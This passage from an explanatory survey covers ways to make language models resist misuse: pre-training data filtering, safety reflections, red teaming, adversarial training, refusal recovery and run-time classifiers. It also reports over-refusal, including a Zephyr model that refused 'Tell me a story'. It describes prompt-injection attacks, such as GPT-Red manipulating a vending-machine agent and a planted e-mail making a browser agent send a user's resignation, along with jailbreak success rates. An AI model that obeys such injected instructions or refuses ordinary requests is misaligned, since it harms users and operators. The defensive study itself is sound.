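Developers filter fine-tuning data to try to keep a model willing to refuse. A developer who controls pre-training can instead try to keep the model from learning certain dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone build a weapon.

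The team used a two-stage filter to limit computation. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers. A simple text search for those terms cleared more than 90% of documents, and only those with at least two matches went to a small classifier. The team trained the classifier on about 198,000 documents, some labelled by experts. Running it took about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The team also tried a stricter filter that removed every document with enough matching terms, or 8–9% of the total.

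The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no visible loss of general ability. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored close to chance. The researchers had removed questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone. This mattered because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test.

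The filtered models also resisted learning the filtered-out knowledge through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on relevant biology papers, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal states when a dangerous topic comes up.

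Still, 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain than the extra steps are to run. The biology papers in their attack came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filter has a larger weakness when a model can search the web. Filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

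Removing toxic text in general has been less successful than removing specialised knowledge. O'Brien's team tested another team's models and found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no rare knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. If so, filtering pre-training data can limit the damage when refusals fail, but it will not keep the refusals in place.

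### Adding safety judgements to pre-training text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that a model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. They built an artificial world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes. A statement that a drug causes heart failure is a useful warning, but a model that learns it may also be able to tell someone which drug would cause heart failure. After the researchers removed every statement phrased as an answer to such a question, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way still answered 43.2% of harmful requests. Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

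The result is a reason for caution when filtering subjects where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. It is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, which removed the dangerous material without measurable harm to other abilities.

Li's team proposes leaving most of the text in place and adding short "safety reflections". They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and the researchers insert the label into the text. After an unsafe label, they add a marker that ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. They later add similar labels to the fine-tuning examples. In the artificial world, the method reduced harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning to 2.2%, with 75.00% accuracy on legitimate questions.

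A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, answered none of the harmful test requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. Two comparison models answered more than 75% after fine-tuning on the harmful data. But the provider had mixed about 30 of its own examples into the user's data and prompted the model to begin each response with a safety judgement. Without those two measures, the model's rates rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 79.50% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

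Reflections therefore suit a company that hosts its model and controls fine-tuning, while removing knowledge can also protect a model that anyone can download. Some companies may not need reflections in pre-training, because models that learned them only in post-training also held up well under harmless fine-tuning and did clearly worse only when the fine-tuning data were harmful.

### Who can afford each option

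The online shop can easily run an open moderation model on its 10,000 dialogues. It could also run DataShield, which needs only 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, but a 20% cut would remove 2,000 dialogues. The shop might do better to read the highest-scoring dialogues and remove only those with an obvious problem.

A company that hosts fine-tuning for many customers can build SQSD's two directions or the deliberately unsafe reference model once and reuse them across customers. It may not need its largest model for scoring. SQSD scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly ordered the risk groups for a 32-billion-parameter version, with attack success rates from 28.91% down to 2.00%. GradShield suits a host with mostly honest customers because nearly all of its computation goes to datasets that fail the first test.

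Only a developer that pre-trains its own models can use the remaining options. O'Brien's filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the run would cost less than $9,000.

Reflections require more computation because the classifier has to process every segment. By the usual rule of thumb, running the 0.6-billion-parameter classifier over the text takes at least 12% as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the share would be about 0.3%, because training takes more computation while the classifier stays the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could save more computation by adding reflections only to the later part of pre-training.

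## Red teaming and training on adversarial examples

A clean training set does not prepare a model for attackers. Ordinary safety examples help only partly, because most pair a plainly worded request with a refusal, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. If a model refuses 99.9% of the possible wordings of a harmful request, someone who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of getting at least one answer.

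In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost all of 330 plain harmful requests. It answered 36.5% of them when an automated search chose text to add to each one, and 54.9% when the researchers varied the settings that control how randomly it picks words.

Adding attacks to the training data can also teach a model the wrong lesson if the attacks are too alike. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) examined a Zephyr model that its developers had trained on attacks built around harmful commands. The model refused even "Tell me a story" and answered only 17 of 40 harmless commands, but it answered some harmful requests when the researchers phrased them politely.

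### From a failure to training data

In red teaming, testers search for a request that makes the model behave unsafely, write variants of it, pair each variant with a safe response, retrain the model on these pairs and search again. At the online shop, a staff member might discover that the assistant gives a customer's address to anyone who claims to be a courier. The team could vary the claimed job, the wording and the language, and pair each variant with a response that explains how to confirm a delivery without revealing the address. It should also add similar but harmless requests, such as a customer asking where the courier left a parcel, and keep some variants out of training. If the assistant still reveals the address in response to those variants after retraining, it has probably learned little more than the wording of the variants it was trained on.

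An attack that works on a model may fail once the model is retrained, so the training data need regular checks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers. They retest both before each round and drop the pair if the model has stopped refusing the first or started refusing the second. Another model writes varied refusals so that the trained model does not memorise one stock phrase.

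The same study found that retraining can lower the attack success rate without fixing the fault. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Ordinary training on red-team examples can teach the router to avoid the experts that produced unsafe answers while leaving those experts unchanged. When the researchers restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. Their method retrains the faulty experts with the router frozen, then adjusts the router.

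### Human and automated attackers

People are good at finding kinds of failure that nobody has listed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes the discovery of new risks among the main benefits of outside testers, who also supply material for automated tests. For example, OpenAI's red teaming uncovered "visual synonyms", which users could exploit to get around content restrictions.

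However, human testing is slow and expensive. The 1,500 hours of outside red teaming for Beam would cost $135,000 at the advertised median of $90 an hour. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), people also cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training requires.

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than human red teamers and adapt to a particular model's weaknesses, but they have traditionally lacked useful variety. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that these attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work.

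Automated red teaming can also miss whole classes of failure because of how developers score the attacks. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that most automated methods use a content-safety model to decide which attacks succeeded. Such a model may recognise abuse or advice on crime but overlook malicious code or leaked data, which matter more as language models gain access to files and other software.

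Padmakumar's team describes each goal in ordinary language and has a large model write examples of it and a scoring rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model is then trained to attack through reinforcement learning. It receives a small reward for a well-formed attack that fails and a large one for an attack that meets the rubric. After training on 36,220 prompts, the model was better at attacking even for goals left out of training, and separate detectors confirmed those successes. The method reduces the need for specialised judges, but someone still has to think of the goal.

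### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, is a model built to attack other models. It specialises in prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that a model reads during a task, such as an e-mail, a web page or a file. If the online shop's assistant reads customers' e-mails, for example, one of them could contain an instruction to send private data elsewhere.

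OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play reinforcement learning, alongside a varied group of defender models. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so they could not earn it by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. This is one reason the resources needed for attack and defence tend to rise together.

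By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including production models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then tested it in three settings outside its training:

- In a copy of a published prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red and human red teamers attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%.
- GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.
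- On 10 tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with instructions to attack, and used fewer tokens.

GPT-Red led by a large margin, 84% to 13%, but the contest counted scenarios, so some of that lead may come from how many attempts a machine can make rather than from creativity. People also designed the scenarios and decided what would count as a failure.

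OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.3, and the finished version in training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested general abilities and over-refusal, and found normal capabilities unaffected.

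GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts in scenarios kept out of training. Even so, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. The model had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and a different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teams, and says that further self-play has already revealed new threats.

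Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, an amount the company calls unprecedented for a project devoted purely to safety. OpenAI can spread that compute over several generations of models. Smaller developers cannot use the attacker, because OpenAI keeps it internal to keep it from criminals. The published results concern prompt injection, so they are weaker evidence of how well the same approach would prevent harmful answers to a user's own requests.

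### Repairing the reward model as well

Retraining on successful attacks can fail if the model that scores the new responses also misses the harm. In RLHF, a reward model that gives a harmful answer a high score will train the main model to repeat it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for failures in both models.

An attacking model with its safety alignment removed writes a disguised harmful request, one harmful answer and one safe answer. It builds each request from interchangeable parts, such as a topic and a plausible setting, and picks parts more often if they have worked before. The main model answers the request, and a judge model rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model separately scores the two prepared answers. The results determine what needs repair.

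| Main model's answer | Reward model's score for harmful text | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | High | Reward model |
| Harmful | Low | Main model |
| Harmful | High | Both |

The reward model is repaired first because its scores guide the main model's retraining. Both repairs also use general examples, to preserve ability, and harmless requests that look harmful, to limit over-refusal.

The researchers tried this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. On eight A100 graphics processors, collecting 4,000 examples took nine hours, repairing the reward model took two and a half, and repairing the main model took one and a half. These 104 processor-hours would cost about $200 at an assumed $2 each.

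With ARES, the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. The same two-stage repair with 10,800 pairs from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF reached only 88%. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10% with ARES and to 9% with PKU-SafeRLHF. Kumar and colleagues found that many of the "preferred" responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are themselves unsafe, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of ARES.

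Repairing the reward model seems to help. When the team trained only the main model, on 3,000 successful attacks, 86% of its responses to HarmBench were safe. When the team also repaired the reward model, 91% were safe, even though it used only 2,000 examples. The two sets of examples may not be strictly comparable.

In a second round of red teaming, the share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, so the repair worked against attacks of the same general kind. ARES covers only single text requests, and Liang and colleagues did not design it to stop attacks that add text found by automated search, like those that succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

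They argue that the remaining failures are mostly ambiguous cases, and that trying to remove them all would cause too many mistaken refusals. One of their experiments is consistent with this: leaving out the harmless look-alikes raised the share of safe responses on another test from 97% to 99%, but mistaken refusals rose from 10% to 19%.

### Searching for the worst case

A red-team loop collects a set of attacks and then trains on it. Adversarial training goes further and searches for new attacks at every training step. It treats training as a contest between two optimisation problems:

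minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a request, y is the desired response, and δ is a change to the request from an allowed set T(x). The inner problem is to find the change that gives the model f_θ the highest loss L. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters θ to lower that loss, averaged over the training data. Suppose three versions of a request have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. Ordinary training on all three would reduce their average, 1.1, while adversarial training would reduce the highest, 3.0. For language models, the inner problem is usually to find the change that makes a particular harmful answer most likely.

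The computation needed to find adversarial examples depends on what the search can change. A search over words has to try many replacements and run the model on each, because words can't be changed by small amounts. A search can instead change the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model converts tokens into before processing them. These numbers can change by any small amount, and a single gradient gives the direction to move all of them.

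Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward passes, which run the model on an input, and backward passes, which calculate gradients. Let B be the number of replacements tried at each step of the search and I the number of steps. One attack then takes:

- word search: I × (B + 2) = 5 × (512 + 2) = 2,570 passes
- vector search: I × 2 = 10 × 2 = 20 passes

The word search is about 128 times as expensive, even though it takes half as many steps. For a whole training run, let u be the number of ordinary examples in each batch, a the number of harmful requests, and T the number of updates to the model. Each harmful request needs two loss calculations, one to make the safe answer more likely and one to make the harmful answer less likely. The totals are:

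N_words = [2(u + 2a) + aI(B + 2)] × T

N_vectors = [2(u + 2a) + 2aI] × T

R2D2, an earlier method that searches for attacks in words, trained for 2,000 updates with 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful requests per batch. This took (576 + 82,240) × 2,000 = 165,632,000 passes, more than 99% of them to search for attacks. CAPO, one of the vector methods that Xhonneux's team developed, trained for 360 updates with 64 harmful requests and no ordinary examples per batch, which took (256 + 1,280) × 360 = 552,960 passes. R2D2 used about 300 times as many passes as CAPO, because it used about 54 times as many per update and ran for more updates.

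Training against changed vectors also protected models from attacks made of real words. In one Zephyr model, it cut the success rate of attacks found by automated text search from 75% to 5%, and of disguised prompts written by another model from 87.5% to 10%. The Zephyr model trained with R2D2 resisted every text-search attack, but 60% of the disguised prompts still worked on it.

The results were mixed. Disguised requests still succeeded against a Mistral model 77.5% of the time. Zephyr was better protected, but its score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 7.28 to 5.51. Each attack test used only 40 harmful requests, so one request shifts the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The search for attacks did matter, since the same training without attacks made almost no difference to a Gemma model.

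Xhonneux and colleagues also cut the search from ten steps to one. By the formula, CAPO would then need 138,240 passes, a quarter as many as before. Gemma became about as robust as with the full search but did slightly worse on general tests.

Searching for attacks takes most of the compute in adversarial training, even when the search is over vectors. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied latent adversarial training, which changes the vectors in a model's inner layers. An eight-step search took about two-thirds of the compute. Their more efficient method runs the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from some layers, and trains only a tiny add-on to the full model. It reduced the compute per step by an average of 29.6%, but the models became easier to attack.

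| Model | Compute saved per step | Attack success, full method | Attack success, cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 14% | 33% |

The saving was smallest on the largest model, which is discouraging for developers of bigger ones. Removing more neurons didn't help. With half of them removed, attacks found on the smaller copy transferred so poorly that the trained Pythia model failed 89% of the time. These models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and He and colleagues leave tests on models that write full answers to future work.

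### Returning to refusal after a harmful opening

Some attacks exploit shallow safety alignment by getting a model past its usual opening refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that most safety-tuning methods still leave models with this weakness.

Since ordinary demonstrations refuse from the first word, Qi and colleagues constructed 256 in which the refusal comes partway through a harmful answer, called safety-recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The training loss is:

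L = −α E[log p(r | x, h_≤k)] − (1 − α) E[log p(y′ | x′)]

The first term, which has a weight of α = 0.2, teaches the model to refuse after the harmful opening. In half the cases k is 0, so the model also practises refusing straight away. In the rest, k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′ to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

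The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already aligned. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Extra text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model improved most on the attack that its training examples imitated, but also became more resistant to two others. Its usefulness fell slightly, with its answers winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. It also lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data, so a few hundred recovery examples could be worthwhile for the online shop. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

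In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why refusal training concentrates on the opening of a response. Responses tend to go on as they began, so the later words of a refusal are easy to predict, and training on them changes little. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.005 halves this limit, from 0.2C to 0.1C. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off closer to 0.5, so the proof describes an extreme version of the effect.

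Because of the same tendency, an attacker can turn a response harmful later on, even after a long refusal, so protecting only the opening is not enough. To address this, Lyu and colleagues combine recovery examples with adversarial training. Their method generates several harmful states at random points in a refusal, picks the one from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to refusing from there. The trained model resisted these mid-response attacks better and remained competitive against several common attacks.

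Recovery examples may not be the only solution. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signals still mark content as harmful deep into a response, even when the model keeps writing it. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn restores the refusal. A developer could do this while the model is writing, without having to construct harmful openings for training.

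## Run-time filters and the response to new attacks

Red teaming builds defences into the model's parameters, so each new attack means new examples, another training run and another round of tests. A run-time classifier works outside the model, so a developer can update it separately. Speed matters because attackers can exploit a weakness until the developer closes it. If they obtain r harmful answers a day, the total is:

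harmful answers before the fix = r × (days to notice + days to fix)

Suppose attackers get r = 40 harmful answers a day, and the developer takes three days to notice the attack and seven to retrain and retest the model. The attackers get 400 harmful answers in total. If the developer can instead retrain a classifier in one day, the attackers get 160, including 120 before the developer notices the attack.

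| Response | Work needed for each new attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | New examples, a training run, tests of safety and general ability | Can change unrelated behaviour |
| Retrain a classifier | New examples, a shorter training run, tests for false alarms | Can block more harmless requests |
| Rewrite a policy that a judge model reads | An edit to the text, tests for false alarms | The judge may not recognise a disguised request |

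Rewriting the policy should be the fastest response to a new attack. With a classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an edit takes effect at once. But a new rule mainly helps against a new kind of harm. If attackers have found a new way to disguise something the policy already forbids, the developer will probably need new training examples.

### How defence scales with compute

Speed would matter less if developers could train a model so thoroughly in advance that new attacks rarely worked. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how the compute needed for attack and defence grows. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), and fine-tuned most of the models as classifiers on 20,000 examples per task.

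The six classification tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, comparing two passwords and comparing the lengths of two words. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which is much easier to score than a written response. The team also tested whether Qwen chat models refused harmful requests. All three attacks added a short string of text to the input, chosen either at random or by an automated search.

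In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They then strengthened the attack for the next round. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Larger models reached a given level of safety in fewer rounds but needed more compute. Size alone was not a reliable defence. Before adversarial training, a Pythia spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size.

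The central result concerns A, the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs, and D, the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the trend was close to a straight line, which corresponds to:

A = k × Dˢ

Here k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to double theirs. For every model size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.7, for example, doubling D would multiply A by only 1.6, and after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute and the attacker 128 times as much. The attacker's success rate therefore rises when both sides double their compute.

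Adversarial training can still be worthwhile. Using just 0.001% of the pre-training compute, it cut the success rate of one attack on the Pythia spam classifiers from 50% to under 10%. Also, D is compute the defender uses once to protect against attacks on any input, while A is the compute the attacker uses on a single input. The slope shows only that a defender who relies on this method has to increase compute faster than the attacker does.

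Defenders do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained models on attack strings added at the end of the input, then tested them with strings placed elsewhere. When the string came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, but some small ones stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model was reliably protected. Training against a strong attack helped against a weaker one, but training against random strings gave large models little protection from an automated search.

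Howe and colleagues still think that larger models could reverse the balance. The lines for larger models were higher, so attackers needed more compute for the same amount of defence compute. A defender who keeps moving to larger models could eventually make attacks take more compute than defence, even if each model's line has a slope below 1. This is an extrapolation from models of up to about 12 billion parameters, the largest of which had only five rounds of adversarial training. The search over vectors that Xhonneux and colleagues developed, which uses less compute, might also improve the slope for defenders, but Howe and colleagues did not test it.

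### Learning from one example of an attack

By 2024, people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that developers accept that some attacks will succeed, watch for them, and block each family of similar attacks after seeing a few examples.

They tested this with six attack strategies and three language models, including GPT-4o. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, screened each request before it reached the language model. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and had another model describe how it worked and write 1,000 attempts in the same style, aimed at different harmful goals. They fine-tuned the guard on these attempts and on ordinary harmless messages, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

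With one observed case per strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold on modified versions that the guard had not seen. Most of the reduction came from training the guard on generated variants of the observed case. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average when the guard trained on repeated copies of the single case, compared with 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 generated variants.

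The researchers compared the retrained guard with four other quick fixes. Filters based on text patterns also cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but attackers who modified their approach got past them much more easily. The retrained guard raised refusals of harmless messages only slightly, but the messages in that test came from the same public collection as the harmless ones used in training, so another service might see a larger increase.

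Peng and colleagues also describe when such a response is good enough. The developer has to discover the attack soon, which depends on monitoring, bug bounties and people who report what they find. It also needs a tested procedure for releasing updates. Most importantly, each failure has to be fairly minor. A few hundred rude answers before a fix are tolerable, but a single complete answer about a weapon may not be. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a fix required and assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards, so their results give little indication of how long the whole process would take.

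The online shop could deal with the false courier the same way, by retraining an open guard model on generated variants and leaving the assistant unchanged.

Later work has tried to find attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this continuously for an agent that operates a user's web browser. OpenAI trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before settling on it. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over them.

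In one demonstration, a planted e-mail caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After the attacker found a new class of such attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's written safety instructions, and can also include attacks seen in real use. The announcement contains no attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, and has since continued this work with GPT-Red.

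### Classifiers trained from a written list of rules

A classifier built from attacks collected one at a time depends on what people have already tried. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The Anthropic team had found that fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

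The rules list both restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted content includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list is essential for limiting over-refusal because it yields harmless examples close to the boundary between the two.

The team turned the rules into training data by having a model without safety training write requests and answers for every category. Another model removed refusals. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and added known disguises, while an automated attacker wrote more attacks. Finally, they added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors. When they discovered a weakness during development, they could change the rules or the disguises and generate new data without collecting any by hand.

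They trained two classifiers on these data. One checks the request. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it.

Sharma's team tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

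On a sample of these participants' requests, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and safety training reduced that only to 14%. Adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because participants often changed the questions to get past the safeguards, which made even successful answers less harmful.

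The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable, so the team built a second version with smaller classifiers and more rules about permitted content. In automated tests, that version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The low refusal figure therefore comes from a different system than the one people attacked for thousands of hours. It is also imprecise, since the increase amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested.

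Sharma and colleagues also tried a quicker approach, instructing a general model to act as the classifier without any training. It used more compute and refused more harmless traffic than the trained classifiers. The difference in compute came partly from model size, because the instructed model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is larger than the Claude 3.5 Haiku they trained.

### Cutting the cost of a filter

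The first generation of classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic's researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). This made attacks harder but increased computation by half, so the researchers looked for ways to run the exchange classifier less often. The table sets the earlier system's computation at 100.

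| System | Cost | Refusals per million queries | High-risk weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

The third system sends everything through a small classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, because they lead to a second check and not to a refusal. Let x be the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic. The small one costs a third as much, so the total is:

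x/3 + 0.10x = 0.433x

Setting this equal to 27.8 gives x ≈ 64. Two-stage checking therefore cuts the cost from 64 to 27.8, while newer models and more efficient software explain the earlier drop from 150 to 64. The small classifier now makes up 77% of the total, so it is the obvious place to save more.

The fourth system replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal states that the main model has already calculated. The probe multiplies each number in hₜ, the internal state at token t, by a learned weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

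zₜ = w · hₜ + b, and p(harmful) = σ(zₜ)

For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe is therefore almost free, and nearly all the remaining cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic that it sends to the larger classifier:

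0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the finished filter would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-classifier system and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

A probe this simple needs careful training, because its score can jump on a single harmless word and one false alarm is enough to interrupt an answer. The team averages the score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. Without averaging, the token scoring 8 would give a probability above 99.9%.

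The second difficulty is that each training label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. The team instead weights the loss at each token by:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum covers every position s in the conversation, and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The penalty is therefore almost zero when the probe scores the harmless opening as harmless, but large when it raises a confident false alarm.

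On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers, the probe stopped attacks nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it does not decide alone on the exchanges it passes on. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm. Combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

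The online shop could train a probe on its own 8-billion-parameter model because it can read the model's internal states, which a customer of a hosted model usually cannot do. A filter also protects only a service that controls access to its model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

### Refusals of harmless requests

At the first generation's published rate of 0.38%, a filter would wrongly refuse 3,800 of every million harmless exchanges. At the new rate of 0.05%, it would refuse 500, a reduction of 87%.

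That comparison overstates the new system's improvement. The 0.38% comes from a small sample and a different set of rules, while the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cunningham's team measured its own version of the older system on live traffic, the rate was 0.073%, so the reduction was about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-classifier system both refused less often than the final one. These rates also count every query that a filter blocks, including any that were harmful. The main achievement is therefore that the new system needs less computation while still refusing rarely.

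An average refusal rate can hide larger effects on some users. Sharma's team found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole, so the filter would have refused a chemistry teacher far more often than most people.

### What red teamers could still break

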